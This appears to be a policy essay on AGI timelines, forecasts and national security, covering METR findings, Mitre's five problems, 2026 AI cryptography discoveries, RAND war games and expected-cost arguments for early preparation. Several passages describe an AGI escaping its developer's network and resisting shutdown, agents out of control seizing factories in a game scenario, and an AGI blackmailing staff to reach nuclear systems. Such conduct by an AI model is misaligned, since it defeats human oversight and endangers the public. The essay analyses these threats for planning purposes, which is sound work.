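In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) thinks the study strongly supports the idea that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately supports the idea that progress would then keep accelerating until it reached superintelligence. The difference is mainly due to limited computing power, because researchers have to test their ideas by training models, and a company's chips can run only so many tests at once.

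Suppose researchers spend 30% of their time waiting for experiments, and AI makes everything else they do instantaneous. The waiting remains, which limits the research to at most 1/0.3, or about 3.3, times its original speed. If AI labour alone has already doubled the speed of a company's research, its researchers can't have been waiting more than half the time to begin with. So Davidson says that the study rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, but not a limit that appears a little later. AI might also raise the limit by choosing better experiments. But some improvements may show up only in much larger training runs, which need more chips however clever the researcher is.

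People also disagree about how far success in mathematics and software will carry over to other work. Toby Ord, a philosopher whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics, although it is beginning to automate proof. Patel replies that this weakness matters less in AI research, because an AI company mainly wants to know whether a change improves its models, which it can measure, while mathematicians want understanding. A system that tried thousands of unoriginal ideas could still find many improvements.

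Patel's reply is reasonable for research that companies can break into well-defined experiments, but results from METR's new tasks suggest that the rest may be harder. Running a research programme requires choosing which questions to pursue and noticing when a measurement is misleading. The models failed at this kind of work when METR asked them to design tests. Progress is uneven even among subjects where answers can be checked. GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch AI's index for mathematics but trailed the older Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering, as Jaeho Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

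Patel still holds some of his earlier doubts. Answering critics in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he calls it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work, because such models lack basic abilities to learn. But he now expects automated researchers to supply those abilities. A planner who accepts Patel's date therefore also has to accept that AI can fix its own main weakness, which nobody has yet seen it do.

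### From a median date to a five-year chance

The forecasts so far give very different dates for different events.

| Forecaster | When | Event | Date or chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | 2023 | HLMI | Median 2047 |
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | 2023 | Full automation of labour | Median 2116 |
| Prediction markets and computing-power models | Early 2026 | AGI, under various definitions | 2030s |
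| LEAP | Spring 2026 | AI better than top experts at 90% of non-physical tasks | Median 2050 |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | Full automation of AI research | Slightly over 50% in 2027 |

A planner with a five-year budget needs the probability of AGI within five years more than a median date. A median of 2040 means a 50% chance of AGI by 2040, and some of that chance falls in the next five years.

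The simplest way to estimate how much is to assume that AGI is equally likely to arrive in any year, provided it hasn't arrived already. If that yearly chance is p, the chance of still having no AGI after t years is (1 − p)^t. At the median, m years from now, this equals one half, so 1 − p = 2^(−1/m). The chance of AGI within five years is therefore

1 − 2^(−5/m).

A median of 2033 is seven years from 2026. The chance that AGI has not arrived within five years is then 2^(−5/7), or about 61%, which leaves a 39% chance that it has. The same formula gives the other rows.

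| Median date | Chance each year | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 9.4% | 39% |
| 2040 | 4.8% | 22% |
| 2047 | 3.2% | 15% |
| 2050 | 2.8% | 13% |
| 2116 | 0.8% | 4% |

When the median moves from 2033 to 2047, the chance of AGI within five years falls by somewhat more than half. So people who disagree strongly about the expected date may disagree less about the near term than it seems.

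The 22% five-year chance assumes that the yearly chance is constant, but the same median is compatible with other five-year chances. Erdil thinks that if AI research automates itself, it may well do so soon, while computing power and AI's abilities are growing fast. If we use the top of Erdil's range, a 20% chance within three years, and assume that such an event would bring full automation, the yearly chance is about 7% until late 2029. It then has to fall to about 4% to give a median of 2040, and the five-year chance becomes 27%. Someone who thinks AGI needs a discovery that will take at least a decade could have the same median and a five-year chance near zero.

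The formula also does not account for disagreement within a group. Suppose 40% of a panel's members are sure that AGI will arrive by 2030 and the rest are sure that it will come after 2060. The panel's median falls after 2060, which the formula would convert into a five-year chance below 10%. But an official who trusted every member equally would put that chance at 40%.

Assuming a constant yearly chance also means ignoring progress in AI. A forecaster who used the formula in 2023 with a median of 2047, then 24 years away, would have moved the median to 2050 by 2026, because three years had passed without AGI. The yearly chance would be the same, even though AI had gone from writing short passages of code to proving famous theorems. Real forecasters look at what AI can do, and many have moved their dates earlier since 2023. The 15% in the table for 2047 is therefore only an illustration,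 because the researchers who gave that date in 2023 might well give a different one today.

The strength of the second premise depends on what "may well" means. The forecasts do not establish that AGI is more likely than not within five years, though some informed people believe it is. But even the later medians, except the 2116 median for full automation of labour, imply a chance above one in ten in that time, unless AGI needs something that forecasters have good reason to think is many years away. The case for arrival within five years is considerably stronger for AI that does most AI research and year-long software projects than for AGI.

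### Who makes the forecasts

Company leaders gain when investors and customers expect powerful AI soon, which is a good reason to discount their dates. Yet in Todd's comparison their forecasts were more accurate than those of superforecasters, who had less to gain. The leaders' position gives them inside knowledge as well as an incentive, since they see unreleased models and know how much computing power they are about to buy. Before its stock-market listing in November 2026, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. The statement could make the shares more attractive, but companies can be sued for misleading investors in this way.

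In October, the *State of AI Report*, by Nathan Benaich of the investment firm Air Street Capital, ended its list of forecasts for the next year with "AGI 2027". Lee objects that the report does not define AGI, so it is unclear how anyone could grade the forecast. Benaich publicly grades the report's earlier forecasts, which few others do. By the report's own count, 33 of its 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025 came true, 13 partly did and 23 failed.

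Kokotajlo wants AI companies to slow down substantially, and an early date for AGI makes a slowdown more urgent. This could bias the forecast, but expecting AGI soon may also lead people to campaign for a slowdown. Erdil works for one of the companies trying to build AGI and gives a later date than most of them would, so a forecaster's employer is a poor guide to their forecast. Sceptics also have reputations to protect. When Eric Schmidt predicted in July 2025 that AI would soon make major advances in mathematics, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

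Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. That is difficult when the companies hold most of the evidence. OpenAI had to approve what METR published about GPT-5.6 Sol. In the study of AI research at Anthropic, METR could share its main conclusions freely, but the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help rival developers. Governments already handle similar commercial secrets when they buy weapons, and officials with security clearances could ask to see the evidence that was removed.

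## What AGI would change for national security

The third premise of the case for planning is that AGI would greatly change national security. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked a Senate subcommittee what the government would do if an AI company announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% in the field. The testimony, which drew on a paper Mitre wrote with Predd a month earlier, covers five problems that AGI might cause: decisive new weapons, shifts in the balance of power, non-experts who can make weapons of mass destruction, AI systems that act on their own, and instability while countries race to build AGI.

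### Five ways AGI could threaten security

The first state with AGI might gain what Mitre calls a "wonder weapon". For example, AGI might exploit flaws in an enemy's networks so well that a single cyberattack would leave the enemy unable to retaliate in kind. But the attack might not be decisive, because an enemy with nuclear weapons could still use them unless the attack disabled those too.

The political scientist James Fearon explains why destroying a nuclear power's entire arsenal at once would be difficult in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. RAND commissioned this collection with Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. A well-prepared nuclear power keeps its weapons on submarines, mobile launchers and aircraft, and in deep or hidden stores. An attacker would have to find and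 destroy all of them at about the same time. The operation would have thousands of steps, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions.

Suppose an attack has to destroy 100 weapons and has a 99% chance of destroying each. If those chances are independent, it destroys all of them only about 37% of the time (0.99^100). Even with a 99.9% chance for each weapon, at least one survives about 10% of the time.

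A cyberattack might work better, because weapons that share software could all fail together. Fearon proposes cutting nuclear command systems off from outside networks. An AGI might get around this by blackmailing the staff, but Fearon points out that if AGI can do anything the laws of physics allow, we can imagine endless threats and have no way to protect against them.

Fearon's argument mainly concerns attacks on a nuclear power's homeland. It is much less reassuring for countries without nuclear weapons, or for a navy that loses the use of its networks in a limited war.

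AGI could also shift the balance of power more gradually, as armed forces adopt it. Mitre expects it to affect contests such as the one between forces that hide and forces that search for them, but it is hard to predict which side would benefit. AGI might help a navy find submarines by combining faint signals from many sensors, or it might help submarines fool those sensors with decoys. Until planners know whether detection or deception will improve faster, they can't tell if they should buy more submarines or fewer.

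Faster economic growth could also shift power, but Fearon thinks it would matter less between nuclear powers than it once did. North Korea has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Nuclear weapons would also deter invasion by a country that AGI had made rich, although that country could still gain influence through trade, aid and arms sales.

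Mitre's third problem is that AGI could act as a "malicious mentor", guiding an untrained person through making a dangerous weapon. The hardest part of making a biological weapon comes after getting the instructions, because the attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Mitre acknowledges this but thinks AI agents may take over some of the practical tasks. The gap between instructions and a working weapon is much smaller for malware, because a model that can explain the code can usually write it.

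Fearon considers the spread of such weapons, and propaganda that lets small groups destroy trust in government, greater dangers than war between major powers. Neither requires AGI. A model that excelled only at biology might be enough to create such a weapon, and Fearon notes that information technology already spreads this kind of propaganda without much help from AI.

An AI system might also escape human control. Mitre describes an AGI that breaks out of its developer's network, operates across the internet and resists attempts to turn it off. To do this, it would need aims that conflict with its developer's, the ability to escape, and enough computing power to keep running elsewhere without anyone stopping it. The last condition may be the hardest to meet while the best models need large numbers of expensive chips, but it will get easier if models become more efficient.

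Finally, the race to build AGI could cause a war even if AGI never arrived. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the Perry World House collection, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not they are right. Leaders who believed a rival was about to gain a decisive weapon might attack first. The weakest step in this argument is that they would have to be confident enough to risk war with a nuclear-armed rival over a project they had little information about. Threats to sabotage a rival's project carry a similar but smaller risk.

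Few of these dangers require AGI as most people define it, and even the decisive weapon might come from a system that excelled only at hacking. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that experts and members of Congress who met in January 2026 expected the risks to emerge as AI gained new abilities, rather than at a single milestone.

### A warning from Los Alamos

Two staff members and a guest scientist at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, think the country's defence plans are already out of date. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) argue that "security cannot be preserved on the present course". They want the United States to strengthen its existing defences and build entirely new ones.

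The main concern is that if AI speeds up science, an enemy might find ways to defeat US weapons faster than the United States can modify them. When defence planners choose a weapon, they have to estimate what science will allow an enemy to do during the weapon's life. The Navy began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031, and plans to keep the class in service until late in the century. Even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take ten years.

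Generous and colleagues give three examples of AI moving far ahead of the earlier trend.

| Problem | Earlier progress | Result with AI | When the earlier trend would have reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the shapes of proteins | Accuracy on the hardest proteins rose from about 14% to 32% between 1994 and 2016 | Nearly as good as laboratory measurement | 2070s |
| Simulating the weather | Computing speed doubled every 18 months | 45,000 times faster | 2045 |
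| Finding new stable materials | About 2,500 a year | Nearly 400,000 | After more than a century |

These are among AI's best-known successes, so a fair test would also include problems on which AI made little difference. Predicting that a compound is stable is also only an early step towards making tank armour from it. Generous and colleagues accept that, as far as they knew, AI had not yet produced a breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority. All three results came from specialised systems, so they are better evidence of the effects of AI in general than of AGI.

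A second argument is that AI could make it much cheaper to search for solutions to problems that are hard to solve but easy to check, such as finding a new way to break a code. Generous and colleagues suppose that six experts, each paid $20,000 a month, might produce one promising idea in a year, for roughly a million dollars. They estimate that AI agents could produce and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars. At 30 cents an idea, each of the AI's ideas could be about three million times less likely to work than the experts' idea and still be worth trying. The argument only holds if some of the AI's ideas are good.

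Generous and colleagues are less pessimistic about nuclear deterrence than their main claim suggests. They think the United States could probably always respond to an attack if it constantly developed new and varied weapons. Fearon holds a similar view, and both accept that developing weapons this way could lead to a dangerous arms race. Deterrence would work much less well against an attacker nobody could identify or an escaped AI that did not fear punishment.

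They also have a stake in the conclusion, since they recommend a large new AI computing facility for laboratories like their own. But they identified code-breaking as a suitable problem for AI, and events in 2026 soon tested that judgement.

### Would the first state to reach AGI stay ahead?

How suddenly AGI would change the balance of power depends largely on first-mover advantage, a lasting gain in power for the state that reaches a capability first.

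One way to gain such an advantage is through automated research, which could turn a small lead into a large one. At the doubled pace that METR estimated in its study of Anthropic, a six-month lead equals a year of progress at the old rate. Generous and colleagues warn that a lead of several months could bring a massive strategic advantage. Mass hacking is another possible route, because AI systems equivalent to a million expert programmers could attack thousands of networks at once, perhaps including those of rival AI laboratories.

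Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who contributed to the Perry World House collection, expects rivals to stay fairly close in AI capability. RAND researchers found that the leading AI companies were years away from reliably keeping out sophisticated state hackers, so other states could steal the best models. A thief would still need enough computing power to adapt a stolen model and run it widely, so a lead in chips might last longer than a lead in ideas.

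Other sceptics emphasise diffusion, the process by which organisations put an invention to use. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that diffusion is slow, so an invention by itself shifts little power. Mitre warned senators about wonder weapons but also told them that, in military history, adopting a technology has mattered more than inventing it first.

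Suppose one country reaches AGI six months before its rival but takes five years to build it into its armed forces, while the rival takes three. The rival will finish a year and a half sooner.

Fearon imagines an AGI that works out how to make swarms of drones fight extremely well. Someone would still have to build the factories, and the armed forces would have to make thousands of decisions about how to use the drones. The people involved in those decisions want different things and know things that others don't. Fearon argues that AGI could not remove these obstacles, however intelligent it was.

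AGI might do much of the administrative work itself, and fear of defeat can make armed forces change quickly. Brundage expects slow purchasing and a preference for human control to delay military use of AI at first, but thinks competition will eventually make delay intolerable.

The two sides are partly describing different uses of AGI. Drones have to be built in factories, so they should spread slowly enough for rivals to respond. But a small team can use a hacking tool or an automated researcher almost as soon as it works. If attackers need a week to exploit a new kind of flaw and hospitals need five years to replace their software, slow diffusion makes the hacking tool more dangerous. Slow diffusion is therefore a good reason to doubt that AGI would quickly let one state dominate the others by force, but a weaker reason to expect little harm.

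### Whether the approach to AGI is more dangerous than its arrival

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the greatest danger comes before AGI arrives, when states cannot tell how advanced their rivals are and assume the worst. She assumes full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. She argues in her contribution to the collection that a faster race would shorten the dangerous period, provided governments could follow one another's progress. AGI might then help prevent wars by forecasting how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade.

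Kreps's main historical example counts against part of this argument. Uncertainty led the United States and the Soviet Union into crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962, but those crises came after the atomic bomb. AGI might likewise leave states as unsure of each other as before. Leaders would also have little reason to trust an AGI's forecasts of war. Fearon points out that there are no real test data for such events, so it would be very hard to tell a good forecast from a misleading one.

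Brundage thinks speed is itself the danger, because companies and governments in a hurry take risks with safety. AI companies had sometimes held models back for many months before release, but by 2025 they were typically giving outside testers a few days or weeks. Brundage accepts that better safety procedures explain some of this change. The leading companies also stated in their safety policies that they might relax their precautions if competitors did. One crisis Brundage fears is a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides escalate a conflict before anyone can intervene.

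Kreps's proposal depends on openness, which a race discourages. States could count one another's missiles, but they can hide much of their progress in AI, because it consists of code and data. Kreps acknowledges that a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that does not. Brundage's case about speed is therefore stronger, at least until governments can reliably check each other's claims.

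Despite their disagreement, both expect serious danger before AGI arrives, and Brundage says the argument for caution does not depend on the concept of AGI. A government that waited for AGI before acting on either analysis would act too late.

### Cryptography in 2026

During 2026, AI began to affect cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret and proves that messages are genuine. HAWK, a candidate for a new American digital signature standard, was designed to withstand quantum computers. It had been through two years of expert review when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened it. One researcher found the attack with the company's Claude Mythos Preview model in 60 hours, at a usage cost of about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With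 Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026). The finding did not affect any system in use.

This cost hundreds of times more than Generous and colleagues had imagined a thousand ideas would cost, but far less than a year's pay for their six experts. HAWK was also the kind of problem they had in mind. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that anyone could check the attack by running the code. Green thought the timing was fortunate because the world was already moving to new cryptography and could test the replacements as it went (quoted in Willison, 2026).

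Later discoveries did concern cryptography in current use. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) advised operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some existing systems (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). These operators already faced a 1 January deadline (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

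Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses did not affect the government's post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They were moving their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years later.

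*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration had asked AI companies to pause this research. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work. VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had complied. The NSA has since disputed reports that it asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The joint statement did not announce a pause, and the companies argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

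These events are good evidence that AI can affect security before AGI arrives. The best public models fall short of most definitions of AGI. Unreleased models may be stronger, but neither company's account of the discoveries depends on the models being AGI. The discoveries still led the NSA to issue urgent advice and two large companies to bring their plans forward by years. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that cryptocurrencies fell sharply and shares in cybersecurity companies rose, even though officials said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". As Mueller's argument suggests, people were reacting to what they believed AI could do.

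However, mathematics suits AI unusually well. Testing an idea in biology takes a laboratory, and testing one in submarine warfare takes a fleet, so similar breakthroughs in those fields may come much later. Officials have also not reported any use of the new findings to attack a live system.

Hacking has changed in a similar way. OpenAI said in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that it would at first limit the model's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that a few days earlier, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies had warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Some of these companies sell security products and gain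 from such warnings, but OpenAI had a commercial reason not to restrict its model.

The cryptographic discoveries give mixed evidence about first-mover advantage. Two companies found weaknesses separately, and VandeHei reports that Google had made some progress too, so others may soon match such a discovery. But a hostile state would probably keep its discovery secret, and even a short lead could expose years of stored messages. Defenders had a head start only because governments, worried about quantum computers, had already begun replacing old encryption.

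The third premise is therefore fairly strong if it means that AI could greatly change security within the planning period. It is weaker if it means that AGI would bring a sudden and lasting shift in power, because that requires an advantage that rivals could neither copy nor counter.

### The "Day After AGI" exercises

Nobody has yet had to manage a crisis caused by AGI, so RAND has people role-play one in its "Day After AGI" exercises. In each two-hour exercise, 10 to 16 people take part, usually as members of the National Security Council advising the president, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and the crisis gets worse or changes direction halfway through.

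*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Players first learn from intelligence reports that China has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company asks for government support because it has passed a threshold that it claims represents AGI. The players must decide whether to believe these claims. They also discuss whether to help American companies with money, energy or classified data, and whether to try to slow China down.

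The players' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who expected a first-mover advantage wanted more aggressive action, which would require bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. Two advisers who both expect "AGI" next year could therefore recommend opposite policies if one means a useful research assistant and the other a decisive weapon.

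In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe another scenario, Robot Insurgency, which they ran four times with different players, beginning in spring 2025. A cyberattack strikes vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are now taking over factories.

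| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government officials | 2 | 3 | 1 | 11 |
| Analysts from RAND and elsewhere | 12 | 10 | 11 | 0 |

The officials who played included civil servants, military officers and former deputy secretaries. Their most important decision was whom to blame, because the government could hardly oppose China and work with it at the same time. Players considered an attack launched by China an act of war and wanted to stop China from moving against Taiwan. If the AI agents were acting alone, players wanted China's help to lock down networks and stop the agents from spreading.

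Players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating suspect data centres. They wanted to shut down the most dangerous machines but did not know which ones they were or whether the government could shut them down. Many of the machines would belong to private companies, and some would come from abroad.

Games expose gaps like these well because players have to turn a general aim into an order someone could carry out. Rich Girven of RAND says their purpose is preparedness, not prediction. Games cannot show how likely a crisis is or whether AI could cause it. In Robot Insurgency, for example, the agents spread around the world within a week because the designers wrote the story that way.

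The games are also an uncertain guide to what a real government would do. Two-thirds of the Robot Insurgency players were analysts, and RAND chose many of the officials because they worked on AI or were interested in it. A president's actual advisers might know less about AI and would have far more to lose.

Repeating an exercise helps to show whether different people reach similar conclusions. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises, with 119 participants in total, in which an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on 43 games of another exercise, Intelligence Rising, and reported that races to develop AI were destabilising. But a game's rules can push every group towards the same result, so repetition cannot establish that the real world works that way.

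The finding about time and definitions is more believable than a forecast from a game would be, because it concerns how the players reasoned. But it still comes from observers' notes on open discussions. RAND could test it more rigorously by giving each group one of two definitions of AGI in an otherwise identical scenario and comparing the groups' advice.

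## The argument for preparing before forecasters agree

The fourth premise of the case for planning is that early preparation helps. People who accept it usually argue that some measures take so long to put in place that a government must start before anyone knows when AGI will arrive. They usually add that being unprepared for AGI would be far worse than preparing for an AGI that never comes.

A government could accept either claim without the other. If a measure takes only a week to put in place, officials can wait for clear evidence, even if the danger is severe. If it takes ten years, they have to decide early, but they may still decide that it isn't worth the money.

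### Lead time and warning

If a security measure takes longer to put in place than the time between the first clear warning of AGI and its arrival, a government that waits for the warning will finish too late. Suppose the Pentagon needs four years to build secure sites for testing dangerous models, and the signs of AGI become unmistakable one year before it arrives. If the Pentagon waits for those signs before it starts building, the sites won't be ready until three years after AGI arrives.

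Planners could get very little warning. Sarma and colleagues think experts may keep disagreeing until developments in AI settle the question, and by then their agreement would be of little use. American analysts had no useful warning of the first Soviet atomic bomb.

In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, RAND researchers Chorev and Predd (2025) point out that the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each upset an American president's foreign policy. Officials could see many of the forces behind these events but mostly failed to plan for the worst outcomes. Chorev and Predd expect AI to be even more disruptive, perhaps within the current presidential term. They think some measures that look unnecessary today will seem obvious in hindsight.

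All of their examples are crises that happened. Officials also foresee many crises that never come, and a fair test would count the effort they waste on those. It is unclear what plan could have kept the Biden administration focused on China after Russia invaded Ukraine. These examples therefore support having options ready more than they support buying anything in particular.

People outside RAND make similar arguments. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, who wrote up the Canadian workshop, want governments to raise awareness, study the risks and develop policies at the same time, because there may not be time to do them one after another. Ojha writes in *Please Look Up* that more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement called "We Must Act Now" in July 2026.

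Sarma and colleagues give examples of work that takes years. Research programmes mature slowly, large computing facilities take a long time to buy and build, and a government can't train specialists in a few months. Even help for people who lose their jobs to AI has to be prepared early. A labour ministry can wait for unemployment to rise before it pays out more, but the laws, the money and the places on retraining courses have to be ready by then.

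### An expected-cost example

Suppose a ministry is considering an emergency system that costs $1 billion and takes four years to build. If the median date for AGI is 2040, 14 years away, and the yearly chance is again assumed to be constant, the chance that AGI arrives within four years is 1 − 2^(−4/14), or about 18%.

That 18% is the chance that the system will be late even if the ministry orders it today. It is a good reason to also look for quicker measures, as Sarma and colleagues recommend in case the shortest timelines are right. But it doesn't show that the four-year system is worth buying, because it can help only after it is finished.

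Suppose the finished system serves for ten years, until 2040. AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 and an 18% chance of arriving before the system is ready, which leaves a 32% chance that it arrives while the system is in service. Call this chance p, the cost of the system C, and the loss it would avert L. On average the system saves pL, so it is worth buying if

pL > C.

With p at 32% and C at $1 billion, L has to be more than about $3.1 billion.

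The ministry could instead wait two years to see whether forecasters agree. The system would then be ready in six years, and the chance that AGI arrives first would rise from 18% to 26%. The delay would cost almost 8% of L on average. If L is $20 billion, that is about $1.5 billion, more than the price of the system.

By waiting, the ministry might also learn that it doesn't need the system. If there is an even chance of this, waiting saves $500 million on average, and the ministry should start now only if L is more than about $6.5 billion. If L is between $3.1 billion and $6.5 billion, the system is worth buying, but the ministry should wait.

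### Where the rule breaks down

The calculation is only as reliable as the estimate of L, which is a guess because there has been no earlier AGI to learn from. An official who thinks AGI would cause $2 billion of avoidable damage should reject the system, while one who expects $20 billion should order it at once.

The rule also holds only if the system works. It might not, because engineers would have to design it before anyone had seen the danger. Britain, for example, prepared for pandemic influenza and then faced a different disease. If the system has only a one-in-four chance of working, L has to be more than about $12.5 billion.

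Very large losses cause a worse problem. Suppose someone claims that a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output, and has a one in 50,000 chance of happening. Then pL is $2 billion, and the ministry should pay $1 billion to prevent it. If the chance is actually one in five million, pL is only $20 million, but nobody could tell the two chances apart. People could therefore use up the ministry's whole budget by describing large enough catastrophes. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that the argument from unequal costs "can justify almost any level of precautionary spending" if people take it to extremes.

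Supporters can reply that AGI is not a remote possibility, since most of the forecasts imply a chance above one in ten that it arrives within five years. This is a good reply about AGI's arrival, but a particular disaster requires more than arrival. Suppose AGI has a 32% chance of arriving while a measure is in place and, if it arrives, a 1% chance of causing the disaster, which the measure has a 10% chance of preventing. The chance that the measure prevents the disaster is then about one in 3,000, and the ministry is again justifying the measure by a tiny probability of averting an enormous loss.

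A fixed budget makes this easier to manage. If officials have to compare each AGI measure with what the same money could do about pandemics, missiles or ordinary cyberattacks, they can't approve everything that beats doing nothing. Officials can also repeat the calculation with a loss one-tenth as large and see whether the measure still looks worthwhile.

### Whether preparing too early is cheap

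The argument from unequal costs holds only if preparation that turns out to be unnecessary is fairly cheap. Sarma and colleagues write that if AGI doesn't arrive until 2050, a government that began preparing in the 2020s will have paid early for test facilities, technical staff and ways to track progress. It would probably want all of these for other AI anyway.

Premature regulation can do much more harm. Large companies can afford to comply with complicated rules more easily than new ones can, and limits on freely available models could leave power with a few developers. Badly drafted rules could even stop people from using current AI for defence. These harms are easier to overlook than a failure to prepare for a disaster, because nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued.

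Supporters of early preparation therefore have a stronger case for staff and test facilities than for restrictions. A plan that encouraged a race to AGI could do the most harm. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn that such a race would itself pose serious national security risks.

### Quantum-resistant encryption

The best precedent for starting early is the replacement of encryption that a quantum computer could break. When the American government began this work, nobody knew when such a computer would exist. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, recalls a joke that quantum computers had been ten years away for 30 years.

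Congress required planning in a 2022 law and asked the White House budget office for a report. The office estimated that federal agencies would need about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035 (OMB, 2024). According to MeriTalk, much of this would pay to replace equipment that can't run the new encryption, and the budget office called the uncertainty in its estimate "high, but expected". The figure leaves out national security systems, state governments and private companies, so the full cost will be much higher.

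A simple inequality from Michele Mosca, a Canadian mathematician, explains why the government didn't wait for a date. Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the number of years it will take to replace the old encryption, and z the number of years until a computer can break it. Some secrets will be exposed if

x + y > z.

A message encrypted with the old method just before the replacement is finished, y years from now, must stay secret for another x years. An adversary can copy and store the message, then read it while it still matters if a computer that can break the old method arrives less than x + y years from now.

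For example, some government files must stay secret for ten years. According to Mondaq, the earlier federal target for the new encryption was 2035, which makes y about nine. The sum is 19, so the files are safe only if no such computer exists before the end of 2045. If agencies finish by the end of 2030 instead, y is four and the files are safe if no such computer exists before the end of 2040.

The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order from June, brought forward the deadlines for the most important systems. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, agencies must replace the methods for setting up secret keys by the end of 2030 and the methods for digital signatures by the end of 2031. The extra year for signatures may reflect a difference in risk. An adversary can store an encrypted message and read it later, but a forged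 signature is useful only while people still accept the old kind, so x is roughly zero for signatures.

The lead-time argument for AGI is Mosca's inequality with x set to zero, which leaves y > z. A government will be late if its preparations take longer (y) than the time left before AGI arrives (z).

The expected date moved after the work had begun. In March 2026 Google urged everyone to be ready by 2029, and the quantum computing scientist Scott Aaronson agreed that this would be wise, according to Semafor. New research had also sharply reduced estimates of how large a computer an attacker would need. Valsorda (2026) responded in *A Cryptography Engineer’s Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines* by dropping the idea of taking time to adapt other software to the new signatures, so engineers now had to fit these much larger signatures into places designed for small ones. Valsorda also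 expected that some security features built into computer chips might not be replaced in time, because hardware takes so long to change.

Valsorda thinks people should ask whether they are sure the computer won't exist by 2030, rather than whether it definitely will. Even if it probably never arrives, users want much better than even odds that their data is safe.

This restates the rule pL > C, which works well for encryption because both the threat and the remedy are clear. Engineers can also check whether a system has switched over. The remedy isn't completely certain, as the attack on the HAWK signature scheme showed.

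People preparing for AGI can't yet describe the remedy in the same way. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, has urged officials to take seriously the chance of transformative AI before the end of the decade. Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* asks what that would mean in practice. Until someone can say what a particular measure would involve, officials can't estimate how long it will take, so they have no value for y in Mosca's inequality.

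### The Strategic Computing Initiative

The Pentagon has planned around machine intelligence before. In October 1983 its research agency, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), published *Strategic Computing*, a plan to combine advances in AI, computer science and microelectronics into a new generation of "machine intelligence technology". The plan presented this technology as an answer to critical problems in defence. Fear of Japan's programme to build advanced computers helped DARPA win funding for the plan.

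DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on the initiative over the next ten years, according to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002). DARPA commissioned the book and later withdrew its support, partly for fear that a favourable history would look like a whitewash. Roland and Shiman found that the initiative never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised, though parts of it did well.

| Part of the initiative | Aim | Result |
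|---|---|---|
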